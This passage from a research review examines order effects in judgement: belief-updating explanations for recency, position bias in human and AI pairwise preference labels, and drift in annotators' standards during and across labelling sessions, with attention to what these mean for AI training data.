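Several explanations predict recency in simple cases, so researchers need to test them where they disagree.

| Explanation | What happens | Prediction that sets it apart |
|---|---|---|
| Contrast, as in the belief-adjustment model | Opposing evidence has more effect on a strong belief | No order effect when all the evidence supports a statement |
| Prior neglect | Each new item dilutes everything before it | An order effect even among supporting items, if they differ in strength |
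| Fading attention | People attend less to each successive item | Primacy that grows with the length of the series |
| Story-building | People fit the evidence into a coherent account | People reassess individual items to match their verdict |
| Low confidence | Inexperienced people overreact to new evidence | Order effects disappear with practice at the same task |

The prediction for prior neglect follows from its equation. Suppose two supporting items have strengths a and b on the log-odds scale, and the prior has weight w. Leaving aside the starting belief, which contributes equally in both orders, the person ends at wa + b in one order and wb + a in the other. The gap is (1 − w) times the difference between a and b. This fits the awkward result from 1993, when order mattered even for evidence on the same side. Prior neglect also limits certainty, because each new item adds to the belief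 while the weight shrinks the existing belief. With a weight of 0.88, even an endless run of identical items can move a person only about eight times as far as a single item.

Sarnoff's card results are hard to explain with the standard forms of either contrast or prior neglect. In both, the new belief depends only on the old belief and the latest item, so people should have given the same answers to the matched questions as to the sequences. But when the odd card came last, the order-dependent people in the weak-evidence group gave estimates 19 points lower than in the matched question, so something about the run itself must have affected them.

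The bead researchers propose that people neglect the prior because they remember their earlier belief only imprecisely and sensibly give it less weight. Forgetting the beads cannot be the reason, because they stayed on the screen. In *Recency effect disappears when information is integrated from independent perceptual sources* (2025), a few participants, who each completed at least 1,200 trials, showed recency when successive signals came from the same source but not when they came from different ones. If people generally discounted older evidence, they should have shown recency in both cases.

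Fading attention could explain primacy, but the basic forms of contrast and prior neglect cannot. None of the recent experiments with people described here found primacy overall, though AI systems may be different. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) describes an experiment in which the same piece of evidence appeared at different points among nine neutral items. In four of the model configurations tested, the evidence changed the model's stated belief more when it came first than when it came later.

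Engel and colleagues looked directly for story-building. Their participants rated how convincing each type of evidence was in an everyday setting, and again after reaching a verdict. The second ratings had shifted towards the verdict by about 5% of the scale, as the story-building explanation predicts. But the shift was similar in every order, so it does not explain the recency effect in the same experiment. The story-building explanation is also hard to refute with order effects alone, because an early story might change how people interpret later evidence, or the last piece of evidence might determine which story they accept.

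The main evidence on low confidence is an experiment with 140 students, reported in *Human Belief Revision and the Order Effect* (Wang, Zhang and Johnson, 2000). Each student played a naval officer who judged from two clues whether an aircraft was friendly. Before any practice, their average belief that it was friendly was 51 on a 100-point scale when the favourable clue came last and 42 when it came first. The gap had disappeared after three rounds of 36 practice trials, in which students could find out what the aircraft really was.

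Practice may have done more than raise the students' confidence. They also learned how reliable the clues were, and many came to react less strongly to each one. In the belief-adjustment model, weaker reactions alone would shrink the gap between the orders.

### Do expertise and training help?

Professional experience does not make people immune to order effects. Pei, Reckers and Wyndelts (1990), in *The influence of information presentation order on professional tax judgment*, asked tax professionals about ambiguous cases. The order of the information affected both how reasonable they thought a tax treatment was and whether they recommended it to the client. The client's preference affected neither, even though it was an obvious commercial pressure.

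It is less clear whether experience reduces the effect. On a scale from 0 to 1, the order gap in the Polish cases was 0.21 for lay people, 0.14 for judges, 0.12 for prosecutors and 0.08 for attorneys. The differences between groups were not statistically significant, but with only 18 prosecutors and 22 attorneys, the experiment could easily have missed a real benefit of experience. The participants also worked from paper booklets, mostly at home, and might have read the halves out of order. Wojciechowski and colleagues repeated the experiment under supervision with 52 students and again found recency.

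Evidence from medicine is divided. Wojciechowski and colleagues describe a 1998 study that found a recency effect in family physicians' diagnoses, and a 2018 study of the same problem that used a different layout and found no order effect. The 2018 researchers suspected that the initial judgement requested in the earlier study had served as an anchor.

The type of training seems to matter. Explaining the task and the evidence did not remove recency in 1993, but practice with correct answers removed it for the students judging aircraft. Developers can't easily offer that kind of practice for preference labels, because there is often no correct answer. Telling people to withhold judgement until the end may not work either. Bessis and colleagues cite a 2005 study in which jurors given that instruction still reached more guilty verdicts when incriminating evidence came late.

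Bessis and colleagues also gave the Polish cases to two OpenAI models. With a single rating, the order gap was 1.23 points for GPT-4o and 0.23 for the newer GPT-5.2, compared with 0.84 for people. Telling GPT-4o to act as a legal expert did not significantly reduce its gap.

### From beads and verdicts to AI outputs

Recency in step-by-step judgement is the finding most likely to carry over to raters. It appeared in experiments with beads, cards, aircraft and a murder trial, and a rater who moves a slider after each argument is doing much the same task. The evidence is a poor guide to how order affects a single verdict on a long text. Results ranged from no significant order effect to a gap of about 15 points, and the studies used a dozen short facts or a brief case summary, far less than many raters read.

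The experimenters also chose evidence that clearly pointed one way or the other. An AI response may mix a sound argument, a doubtful figure and a useful example, and the rater has to decide what each is worth. Order probably matters more when the evidence conflicts more sharply. Among the Polish cases, the order effect was largest in one where a suspect confessed to possessing amphetamine but a laboratory found only salt and caffeine. It was smallest in one where the two halves of the evidence disagreed only about whether the suspect had an accomplice. By analogy, order should matter more when two AI responses contradict each other than when they give similar answers in different words.

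Raters can also often scroll back, unlike the participants in the theft case. Rereading might weaken recency effects by making early material fresh again, but these effects still occurred when the beads and cards were visible.

The summary in Sarnoff's comparison was a single probability, with no reasons attached. A written summary of a debate presents some of the arguments in its own order, so a rater who reads one could still show an order effect.

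## Do people prefer an AI response because of its place on the screen?

For many preference labels, a rater sees two finished responses, usually side by side, and picks the better one, which is a simpler task than weighing evidence for and against a claim. The order effect in this task is position bias, a tendency to favour the response in one position. In the largest human datasets, this bias averages only a few percentage points. But few researchers have measured how often people change their verdict when two AI responses swap positions, and their results differ widely.

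### The swap test

A swap test shows a rater the same pair of responses twice, with their positions switched the second time. The rater is consistent if she picks the same response both times, but if she picks the same position both times, she has changed which response she prefers.

The test gives two figures. The flip rate is the share of pairs on which the verdict changes. The net preference is how much more often raters choose one slot than the other, across all their judgements. Here are two imaginary groups, each judging 100 pairs in both orders.

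| | Same response twice | First slot twice | Second slot twice | Flip rate | Net preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 90 | 10 | 0 | 10% | 10 points for the first slot |
| Group 2 | 60 | 20 | 20 | 40% | None |

When a rater picks the same response in both orders, she chooses each slot once, so the pair adds nothing to the net preference. When she flips, she chooses either the first slot twice or the second slot twice. The flip rate is the sum of these two kinds of flip, and the net preference is the difference between them. The net preference therefore cannot exceed the flip rate, but it can be zero even when the flip rate is high, if the two kinds are equally common.

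An AI judge can change its verdicts with the order of the responses and still choose each position about half the time. Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, had AI judges compare summaries of news articles in both orders. In one layout, GPT-OSS-120b picked whichever summary was shown first both times on 11.3% of pairs, and whichever was shown second both times on 12.3%. Its verdict flipped on nearly a quarter of pairs, but it chose the summary shown first 49.5% of the time overall, which looks fair.

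Some flips are ordinary inconsistency. A rater who picks the response she generally prefers 80% of the time, whichever slot it is in, would flip on 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% of pairs, half in each direction. To account for this, researchers also need to show some pairs twice in the same order. *Judging the Judges* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2025) does this for AI judges, with separate measures for stability under repetition, consistency under a swap and fairness between slots.

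That kind of noise does not affect the net preference. Let p be the chance that a rater picks response A when it comes first, and q the chance when it comes second. If her two choices are independent, she picks the first slot both times with probability p(1 − q) and the second slot both times with probability (1 − p)q. The net preference is the difference, p − q, which is the order effect. If p is 58% and q is 47%, the net preference is 11 points, while the flip rate is about 50%.

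Opposing biases can also cancel out. If half the raters always choose the left response and half always choose the right, the net preference for either side is zero, but every verdict flips when the responses swap places, and the labels contain no information about quality. Biases can cancel out across types of material too. Yin, Vardi and Choudhary (2025) found in *Fragile Preferences* that AI models choosing between résumés or paint colours favoured the first option when both were good and the second when both were poor. An average over good and poor pairs could hide both tendencies.

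### What the human data show

The largest human dataset concerns school essays, not AI outputs. No More Marking, which runs large school assessments, asks judges to choose the better of two scripts. They chose the left script in 19,003,267 of 37,264,475 decisions, or 51%, a net preference of 2 percentage points. With so many decisions, chance is not a plausible explanation. If the scripts were assigned to sides at random, the judges slightly favored the left. In a Bradley–Terry model, a 51% share corresponds to a score gap of 0.04, a tenth of the gap for a 60% share.

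Position could have a small effect on average but a larger one on close pairs. If it matters only when two responses are almost equally good, and one pair in ten is that close, the net preference on those pairs would be ten times the average, or 20 points. We can't tell from the total count whether this happens. We also can't get a flip rate from it, because the count comes from ordinary rating, not a swap test.

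*HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) describes a set of human preferences in which annotators favoured the second response by 5.1 points. The paper suggests that stronger models may have written more of the second responses, or that the response annotators read last may have made a stronger impression on them. Only the latter would be an order effect, and it's impossible to tell from the preferences alone which explanation is right.

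Koo, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators*, ran a swap test with people. They divided 75 crowdworkers into 25 groups of three. Each group judged 15 pairs of AI answers to one question in both orders, with no option to declare a tie. The reported order bias was 0.20, meaning that workers on average picked the same slot both times for three of their 15 pairs.

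This 20% is only part of the flip rate. Koo and colleagues counted preferences for the first and second slots separately, and for people they reported only the larger rate, without saying which slot people favored. The rate for the other slot could be anywhere from 0 to 20%, so the flip rate was between 20% and 40%, and the net preference was between 0 and 20 points.

At one end of that range, the workers would have a net preference of 20 points, ten times the lean in the essay data. At the other end, they would have no lean but would be very inconsistent. Someone who picks her preferred answer 72% of the time, whichever slot it is in, flips on about 20% of pairs in each direction, compared with 25% for someone who chooses at random.

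The workers might have flipped more often under other conditions. Each of them saw the same pair twice within a set of 30 and could have remembered their first choice. The instructions also told them to open System A's answer first and System B's second, so each answer's slot matched its intended place in the reading order.

Human verdicts were much steadier in *PARIKSHA* (2024), a multilingual study of AI outputs. The researchers repeated a random 10% of the comparisons with the options reversed, and on average more than 90% of the human verdicts stayed the same. Any net preference for either position was therefore below 10% on average. Ties may explain part of the difference from Koo and colleagues' result, since a pair that a rater calls equal in both orders counts as consistent. Raters in *PARIKSHA* did use the tie option, picking a winner in only 53% of cases where they judged that both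 responses contained invented content.

Annotators favoured response A more strongly in *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 2,205 response pairs in seven languages. Excluding ties, they preferred it in 58% to 64% of judgements on relevance, naturalness, truthfulness and overall quality. But the researchers swapped the order of the responses only for AI judges, so the human preference may instead reflect response A coming from a better model more often.

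By contrast, *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) reports that people preferred the second response almost exactly 50% of the time, with the positions randomised. This is good evidence of no net preference for either position if people saw the responses in those positions. But if the researchers shuffled the pairs after people had voted, the split would be close to 50% however biased the voters were.

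| Human judgements | AI outputs? | Flip rate | Net preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| School essays | No | Not measured | 2 points, left |
| HelpSteer2 preferences | Yes | Not measured | 5.1 points, second |
| Koo and colleagues' crowdworkers | Yes | 20–40% | 0–20 points, slot not reported |
| *PARIKSHA* raters | Yes | Below 10% | Below 10 points |
| *PRIMEAPE* annotators, ties excluded | Yes | Not measured | 16–28 points, response A |

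Only two rows come from tests that swapped the responses' positions, and neither shows which position raters preferred, if any. The three rows that do show a preferred position may reflect which responses were placed in each position.

Public arenas, where visitors compare AI models, could add far more data. In *Chatbot Arena*, as *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) describes it, visitors see two answers side by side, labelled "Model A" and "Model B". They vote for A, B, a tie or "both are bad", and learn the models' names only afterwards. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) reports about 137,000 votes with a clear winner from Compar:IA, a French arena. Counting the votes for each side would be easy, and if the sides are random, the count would give a good estimate of the net preference, but published left-right rates are hard to find. Measuring a flip rate would require visitors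 to judge the same answers again with the positions swapped.

People may favour a response's position for reasons unrelated to reading, such as how easy it is to select. *Copilot Arena* (2025) describes a tool that shows programmers two code suggestions, one above the other. They accept the top one with Tab and the bottom one with Shift+Tab, so the top one is slightly easier to choose. The designers randomise the order to keep a top-bottom bias out of the results.

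### Does the first response gain, or the last?

Evidence from outside AI suggests that the effect of position depends on the number of options. In *Quantifying the Impact of Cognitive Biases in Question-Answering Systems* (2019), crowdworkers who saw two answers in random order chose the first less often than the second. When they saw eight answers, they preferred those near the top. People may read both answers when there are only two, which would favour the later one, but stop partway down a list of eight, which would favour the earlier ones.

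Dery (2022), in *Interactive and Iterative Peer Assessment*, found no significant order effect when 244 students graded their classmates' project presentations. The students gave each project one of five grades straight after the talk, and had to choose between projects they had graded equally. Neither the grades nor the choices significantly favoured earlier or later talks. But everyone in a session heard the talks in the same order, and there were only ten sessions, so differences in project quality could have hidden a modest effect. The students also judged the talks from memory, which is quite unlike looking at two responses on a screen.

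The belief-adjustment model predicts that a rater who judges once, after reading two long, complicated texts, will favor the later one. The HelpSteer2 preferences fit this prediction, if the lean was a real order effect. The essay data do not, unless many judges read the right-hand script first. Judges may also have gone back and forth between the scripts. An eye-tracking study of people comparing AI responses could separate the effects of place and reading order.

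### AI judges flip too, but in different ways

Researchers have much more evidence about AI judges than about human raters. In Zarei and colleagues' study, four AI judges compared summaries of 200 news articles, with the article placed either before or after the summaries. When the judges had to pick a winner, between 24% and 53% of their verdicts changed when the two summaries swapped places, depending on the judge and the layout. In seven of the eight combinations of judge and layout, the judge favoured the summary next to the article. DeepSeek-V3.1 chose the first summary in both orders for 52% of pairs when the article came first, but for only 7% when it came last.

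Mikhailov and colleagues showed 12 judges each pair of responses in both orders. On average, the judges picked the first slot both times on 15.0% of comparisons and the second slot both times on 4.2%. GPT-5 instead favored the second slot, picking it both times on 6.1% of comparisons and the first on 1.0%. Qwen3-32B had almost no net preference but kept only 68% of its verdicts after a swap, and many of the others changed between a winner and a tie. In *The Assistant's Ideal Self* (2026), models chose which of two qualities a future update should improve. GPT-5.6-Terra, a newer model, scored only 0.07 for position bias on a scale from 0 to 1, but 18.8% of its winners changed when the order was swapped.

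Position matters more when the two responses are close in quality. *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators* (2023) reported that GPT-4's verdicts depended heavily on position when the responses had similar scores. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) reported that position bias could almost disappear when one model was much better than the other. Shi and colleagues confirmed that the quality gap is important in a study of 15 judges and more than 150,000 evaluations.

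Yin and colleagues found that position can override an AI model's preferences, which does more harm than breaking ties between equally good responses. At the setting that makes a model's answers least random, each of three models almost always chose the same position when comparing colours of similar quality. When the researchers made the answers more random and repeated the comparisons many times, they found a significant preference for one colour in eight of 12 combinations of model and colour group, which position had overridden at the first setting.

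### When AI judges supply the labels

Position bias in AI judges matters for training because developers use the judges' verdicts in place of human labels. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023), an early study of this practice, the smallest of three judges picked the same position in both orders on 56% of pairs, and the largest did so on 18%. In those cases, the largest judge favoured the first position 94% of the time, so its net preference for that position was about 16 percentage points across all pairs.

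The judge in *Direct Advantage Regression* (2025) tended to favor the second response. It agreed with people 63.03% of the time when the response they preferred came first, and 69.30% of the time when it came second. Switching the order therefore changed at least 6% of the labels. Randomizing the order would keep a reward model from learning to favor one system because of its position, but it wouldn't remove the errors in individual labels.

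AI verdicts cost little to collect, but they are weak evidence of how people behave. AI judges differ from one another on the same material, and nothing indicates which of them resembles a human rater. Some causes of their bias may also have no human equivalent, since a person who reads a summary next to an article can look back at the other summary as often as she likes.

Direct comparisons also show that AI judges and people have different position preferences. No More Marking had Claude 3.5 Sonnet judge 398 of its essay comparisons. The model changed 23% of its decisions when the essays swapped places, and it tended to prefer the second essay. The human judges in No More Marking's database slightly preferred the essay on the left. In *Automated Concept Discovery*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the second response more than 60% of the time, while people chose it about 50% of the time.

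People are not necessarily less affected by order than AI judges. Koo and colleagues concluded that people were less biased on average, but when GPT-4 saw each pair in both orders, it chose whichever response came first on 17% of pairs and whichever came second on 6%. That total of 23% is near the bottom of the possible range for people in the same study.

### Scoring one response at a time

Developers can avoid giving responses different places on the screen by asking raters to score each one separately. *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (Song, Riley and colleagues, 2025) compared this approach with side-by-side rating. Professional translators judged machine translations from Chinese to English and from English to German in three ways. They marked errors in one translation at a time, marked errors in two side by side, or chose the better of two.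 The same three people judged each translation under all three methods.

The table reports agreement as Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 when raters agree no more than they would by chance and 1 when they agree perfectly. Each cell gives the result for Chinese to English first, then English to German.

| Method | Agreement | Ties | Time per translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| One at a time, marking errors | 0.22, 0.23 | 7%, 7% | Baseline |
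| Side by side, marking errors | 0.25, 0.36 | 17%, 12% | About 20% more |
| Side by side, choosing the better | 0.24, 0.24 | 19%, 16% | About 60% less |

Single scoring produced fewer ties, partly because the translators treated identical errors differently. When two Chinese-to-English translations contained the same error, the translators marked it consistently 27% of the time if they saw the translations separately and 68% of the time if they saw them together. Translations of equal quality can get different scores when a translator notices an error in one and misses it in the other.

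These inconsistencies had little effect on the ranking of whole translation systems. All three methods ranked every pair of Chinese-to-English systems in the same order, and for English to German the only disagreement was not statistically significant. Averaging over many translations removes much of the noise. But a reward model learns from labels on individual responses, where a missed error can determine which response is preferred.

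Song and colleagues collected the single scores in 2023 and the side-by-side ratings in 2024, so the translators' extra experience may explain some of the improvement. Higher agreement also doesn't rule out position bias in the side-by-side ratings. If several raters see a pair in the same order and tend to favour the same slot, that shared bias will make them agree more often.

Single scores can also be too coarse to separate two responses. In the HelpSteer2 data, annotators rated the helpfulness of each response on a five-point scale. When two responses had the same score, annotators who compared them directly still consistently preferred one of them 45.5% of the time.

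Single scoring is vulnerable to order effects mainly because the rater has to keep the same standard from one item to the next. After a run of poor responses, an average one may look good and get a 4 instead of a 3. When she compares two responses on one screen, the same shift raises her opinion of both and need not change which one she prefers. But if she scores them an hour apart, her standard may change in between, and the difference between the scores will include that change.

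## How do earlier items in a rating session change later labels?

Studies of labelling suggest that a rater's standard shifts during a session, usually slightly and in a direction that depends on the task. Most of the evidence concerns tweets, translations and other short texts.

### Four mechanisms

Earlier items could change later labels in at least four ways, and each should leave its own pattern in the data.

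| Mechanism | What happens | Expected pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Contrast | A good item makes the next one look worse | Lower scores after good items |
| Assimilation | The rater starts from her last score and adjusts too little | Higher scores after high scores |
| Gambler's fallacy | The rater expects labels to alternate | Fewer repeated labels than chance would give |
| Fatigue | The rater takes less care as she goes on | A change with place in the session, whatever came just before |

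A rater who believes about half the items deserve a "yes" may feel that a "no" is due after three "yes" labels in a row. This is the gambler's fallacy, which also leads roulette players to expect black after a run of red.

These patterns can be hard to tell apart. Contrast and the gambler's fallacy both push a label away from the one before it. Fatigue can look like assimilation, because a tired rater who keeps pressing the same button also gives neighbouring items similar labels. Contrast and assimilation can also cancel out, which may hide both effects in a rater's labels.

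Items further back in the session also affect ratings. Listeners who score synthesised speech tend to use the whole scale, whatever range of quality they hear. *Investigating Range-Equalizing Bias in Mean Opinion Score Ratings of Synthesized Speech* (2023) describes an earlier experiment in which listeners' scores could change with the proportion of good and poor samples in the test, even though they heard the same reference samples throughout.

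### The pull of the previous label

Mathur and colleagues looked for these patterns in four older crowdsourced labelling tasks. They used a regression, which in words is:

label = constant + b × previous label + c × expert label + random error

The expert label is a proxy for the item's true quality. Without it, high ratings for two good items that happened to be adjacent would look like assimilation. If raters judge every item on its merits, b is zero. A positive b suggests assimilation, and a negative b suggests contrast or the gambler's fallacy.

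Two of the tasks had two possible answers. In one, workers judged whether one sentence followed from another, and in the other, they judged which of two events happened first. Among workers who matched the experts at least 60% of the time, b was −0.17 for the sentence task and −0.57 for the event task. These figures are in log-odds, so giving one answer to an event question multiplied the odds of giving it again on the next question by about 0.57. An event question that would get a particular answer 50% of the time after the opposite answer would get it 36% of the time after the same answer. For the sentence task, the drop is from 50% to 46%.

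The effect was not significant in either task until the researchers removed workers who had given every item the same label. Mathur and colleagues leave open whether contrast or the gambler's fallacy caused it. The gambler's fallacy seems more likely for the event labels, because "before" is neither better nor worse than "after", so there is little to contrast. Mathur and colleagues also cite evidence of the fallacy among loan officers, asylum judges and baseball umpires.

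Scores for machine translations showed the opposite pattern. At least 15 workers used a slider to rate each of 12 batches of 100 Spanish-to-English translations. The researchers standardized each worker's scores by subtracting that worker's average and dividing by that worker's standard deviation. Among the most reliable workers, a previous score one standard deviation higher raised the next by 0.030 standard deviations. Among workers who had failed the quality checks, it raised the next by 0.192.

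Among reliable workers, the effect of the previous score on the next one weakened over a batch, from 0.044 in the first third to 0.015 in the last. Fatigue would more likely have made it stronger. Mathur and colleagues suggest that workers relied on their previous score early in the batch because they were still settling on a scale.

A fourth task, in which workers rated news headlines for six emotions and overall positivity, showed no effect among reliable workers. Each worker gave six other ratings between one anger score and the next, which may have kept the earlier score from influencing the later one. The dataset was also small.

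### Why a shared order does not average out

Mathur and colleagues also grouped the translations by the score the same worker had given the previous translation. Translations that followed a score in the top third scored an average of 0.18 standard deviations higher than those that followed a score in the bottom third. The researchers considered this difference large enough to change the ranking of translation systems if one system's output always came after good translations.

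The gap of 0.18 is larger than the regression implies. If scores follow a bell curve, the top and bottom thirds are about 2.2 standard deviations apart on average, so a b of 0.030 predicts a gap of about 0.07. The regression probably understates the effect because the translations had no expert labels. It used the workers' average score, which already includes any shift that the order caused in all the workers' scores. The comparison of thirds may overstate the effect because it doesn't control for quality, and good translations may have followed good ones by chance.

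Averaging scores from more workers reduced the gap only slightly, from 0.14 with five workers to 0.13 with ten and 0.12 with 15. All the workers on a batch had seen the translations in the same order, so the order tended to affect their scores in the same way.

A simple model shows why the gap persists. Suppose each score is the sum of three parts:

score = true quality + shift from the order + personal error

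Averaging the scores of n raters divides the typical personal error by the square root of n. If every rater sees the same order, that order shifts each score by the same amount, and averaging doesn't reduce the shift. For example, if the shift is 0.1 and the typical personal error is 0.7, averaging 15 raters reduces the personal error to 0.18 and averaging 100 reduces it to 0.07, but the shift is still 0.1. If each rater sees a separate random order, as Mathur and colleagues recommend, the shifts differ between raters and mostly cancel.

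Showing raters items in the same order raises agreement between them, as a shared position bias does, so a developer who checks quality by measuring agreement will not detect the order effect.

The order of the systems within each batch was random, so over many sentences each system followed good and bad translations about equally often. The rankings of whole systems should therefore be sound. But the scores of individual translations remain biased, and Mathur and colleagues warn against training automatic metrics on them. The same warning should apply to training reward models on individual ratings.

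### From the first tweet to the fiftieth

Beck and colleagues had 908 raters each label one batch of 50 tweets from a set of 3,000. At the start of a batch, raters called roughly 31% of tweets hateful and 59% offensive. Over the batch, those rates fell by 2.8 and 4.5 percentage points, so the hateful label became about 9% less common and the offensive label about 8% less common.

Beck and colleagues tentatively suggest fatigue or boredom as the cause. Another possibility is that raters grew used to offensive language, so a tweet that would have shocked them at the start seemed mild after 40 others. That would be a contrast effect built up over the session. A tired rater makes more mistakes, whereas one who has grown used to offensive language consistently applies a different standard.

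The data can't settle the question, because each tweet kept the same position in its batch for all 15 raters who saw it. The decline therefore comes from comparing different tweets, with only 60 at each position.

This also makes the decline less certain than it appears. The published standard errors are about as large as they would be if all 44,550 annotations were independent, but 15 labels for one tweet in one place are not 15 separate tests of that place. If two raters' labels for the same tweet have a correlation of 0.3, the standard errors should be about 2.3 times as large. The decline in hateful labels would then be 1.7 standard errors from zero, which chance could produce. The decline in offensive labels would be about 2.5 standard errors from zero, which is harder to attribute to chance.

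### Two questions about the same tweet

*Annotation Sensitivity* (Kern, Eckman and colleagues, 2023) describes a 2022 experiment in which raters answered two questions about every tweet, whether it was hateful and whether it was offensive. They called 46.6% of tweets hateful when that question came first and 39.3% when it came second. The share they called offensive changed little, from 33.8% when that question came first to 35.4% when it came second.

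Kern and colleagues then ran the larger experiment that supplied Beck and colleagues' data, assigning raters at random to five layouts.

| Layout | Hateful | Offensive |
|---|---|---|
| Both questions on one screen | 26.8% | 51.6% |
| Hateful, then offensive, for each tweet | 29.6% | 58.8% |
| Offensive, then hateful, for each tweet | 28.2% | 58.5% |
| Hateful for all 50 tweets, then offensive for all | 33.5% | 54.4% |
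| Offensive for all 50 tweets, then hateful for all | 31.8% | 59.0% |

When the questions alternated, asking about hatefulness second lowered the share of hateful labels by 1.4 points, far less than in 2022. When raters answered one question for the whole batch before starting the other, they applied each label less often in the second pass, by 1.7 points for hateful and 4.6 for offensive. Showing both questions on one screen changed the labels more than reversing the order of alternating questions did.

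Kern and colleagues suggest that raters did worse in the second pass because they were tired. If so, labels should have kept changing during that pass. Beck and colleagues estimate that hateful labels fell by about 6 points over the second pass, while offensive labels fell by less than 1 point, so fatigue explains the hateful labels better than the offensive ones.

To see whether such differences affect trained models, Kern and colleagues trained BERT models, which are much smaller and older than today's chatbots, on the labels from each layout and tested them on labels pooled from all five. When the questions alternated, balanced accuracy at detecting hateful tweets (the average of the success rates on hateful and other tweets) was 70.4% if the raters who supplied the training labels answered the hate question first, and 68.1% if they answered it second. Asking about offensiveness second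 did not lower accuracy at detecting offensive tweets.

The models did no better on test labels from their own layout than on labels from the others. If each model had learned a distinct standard from its layout's labels, it should have predicted those labels better. The layouts may instead have differed mainly in how noisy their labels were, although modest changes in a standard would be hard to detect with 2,250 training tweets.

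### Drift over hours, days and months

Newer studies follow individual raters for longer. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) uses data from 2,571 people who each labelled 200 small pictures of objects. Each picture has a correct label, so a change in accuracy can't be a change in taste. On average, people were right 94.9% of the time. One person was nearly perfect for about 120 pictures and then deteriorated sharply. Another improved at first, stayed near perfect for most of the session, slipped in the second half and partly recovered. The researchers chose these two because their accuracy drifted, so their results don't show how common such drift is.

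Agreement between raters can also decline over weeks. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026) had three students label the sentiment of 3,565 tweets in Setswana, a southern African language. Agreement, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, fell from 0.92 in the first full batch to 0.60 in the seventh. Speed did not explain the drop, since the students spent about as long on the tweets they agreed on as on the others.

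Abdulmumin and colleagues suspect that two of the three students began labeling tweets without much thought, because their runs of identical labels grew longer. Across all three students, the average run rose from about 1.4 or 1.5 labels in training to between 1.7 and 1.9 in the last batches. But labels in random order, in the same proportions as in the final dataset, would give an average run of about 1.6. The later runs are only slightly longer than that, and a change in the mix of tweets could explain the difference.

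The best predictor of agreement was the time between the first and last student's label for a tweet. Agreement was 0.98 when all three students labelled a tweet within a minute, and 0.65 when the first and last labels were more than a day apart. Abdulmumin and colleagues think that students working at the same time were in a similar frame of mind and interpreted borderline cases the same way. However, the students labelled the early batches at about the same time and the last batch weeks apart, so the effect of the time gap is hard to separate from the effects of other changes over the term. Students who work through a list together may also discuss it.

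A more direct test is to show raters the same item twice. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026) asked two experienced researchers to mark uses of the phrase "rather than" in scientific papers as annoying or legitimate. Each saw 1,000 examples in a separate random order, with 80 of them repeated later. One rater labeled 61 of the 80 the same way both times, and the other 67. Few of the changes were into or out of "annoying", so the raters were inconsistent but did not drift much in a single direction.

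One of the two raters became easier to annoy between sessions, marking 5.6% of the uses from 2026 papers as annoying in the first batch and 10.0% in the second, which came on a different day. There was no trend within either batch, so a study that looked only within sessions would have missed the shift. The team had analysed the first batch between the two sessions, which may have changed what both raters noticed.

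A rater's scores for the same texts can change a lot over several months. For *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (Gailit, Muischnek and Sirts, 2025), people scored 1,000 Estonian texts from 0 (fully objective) to 100 (fully subjective). After four months, two of them scored 250 of the texts again. Their new scores correlated with their own earlier scores at only 0.58 and 0.42. The two raters' new scores correlated more strongly with each other, at 0.68.

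These figures exaggerate how unstable the raters were in general. Gailit and colleagues had chosen 220 of the 250 texts because one person's score was more than 50 points from the average of the other two. Some of those scores were probably slips, which a second reading would correct. For comparison, an AI rater, GPT-5, scored all 1,000 texts three times, and its runs correlated with each other at about 0.98.

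One of the Estonian raters described an experience consistent with a contrast effect. After several subjective texts in a row, the rater felt increasingly alert to signs of objectivity and thought they had given the next texts lower scores as a result. Gailit and colleagues did not test for this effect, but it could have contributed to disagreement between raters because each rater saw the texts in a different random order.

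### Ratings of chatbot responses

Published measurements of session effects in preference labels for chatbot responses are hard to find, but two studies of other AI outputs offer related evidence. In *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), people who graded the outputs of language models changed their criteria as they went. Two participants had required every entity in a response to be a proper noun. After seeing how much the responses varied, they wanted to require only that most entities be proper nouns. An output that failed under the first rule could therefore have passed if it had been graded later.

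In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025), people rated AI-generated research ideas in two waves, and rated a control idea in both. If someone scored the control idea a point higher in the second wave, the researchers subtracted a point from that person's other second-wave scores. Without such a correction, a developer who had people rate an old system in one month and a new one in another could mistake more generous scoring for a better system. However, a careless second rating of the control idea would shift all of that person's other second-wave scores.

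Side-by-side comparison partly protects against a shifting standard, but not against the gambler's fallacy. A rater who has picked the left response several times in a row may feel that the right one is due. Suppose a rater picks the better response 75% of the time when it is on the opposite side from her previous choice. If the tendency were as strong as in Mathur and colleagues' event task, she would pick it only 63% of the time when it is on the same side. If sides are assigned at random, this favours no system, but it makes individual labels less accurate.

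*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* considers changes in raters, for instance after long spells of distressing work. Averaging many labels weakens the effect of these changes if raters drift independently in different directions, but if the working conditions push most of them the same way, the shift stays in the average even when they never see each other's labels. The paper proposes ways to test for this but doesn't report any measured effect.

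Most existing datasets are of little use for testing these ideas. The same paper notes that preference datasets often include timestamps but usually lack a record of what a rater had already seen, how long she had worked and when she took breaks. Harmful-language datasets have the same problem, although order effects are better known in that field. Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026), in *Who and What?*, analysed more than 205,000 annotations from four major datasets to find out why raters disagree. They could not account for differences between batches, because none of the four datasets recorded which batch an item belonged to.

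## What happens when raters see a summary, a critique or a suggested label first?

Developers often give raters a tool that suggests a label, summarises a long output or lists its flaws, and the raters then confirm or correct what it shows. In recent experiments, people adopted many of these suggestions, and correct ones usually made them more accurate. The effect of wrong suggestions depended on what the tool displayed. Few experiments have varied when the help appears, and most of those did not involve raters of AI outputs.

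### Anchor, reading guide or evidence

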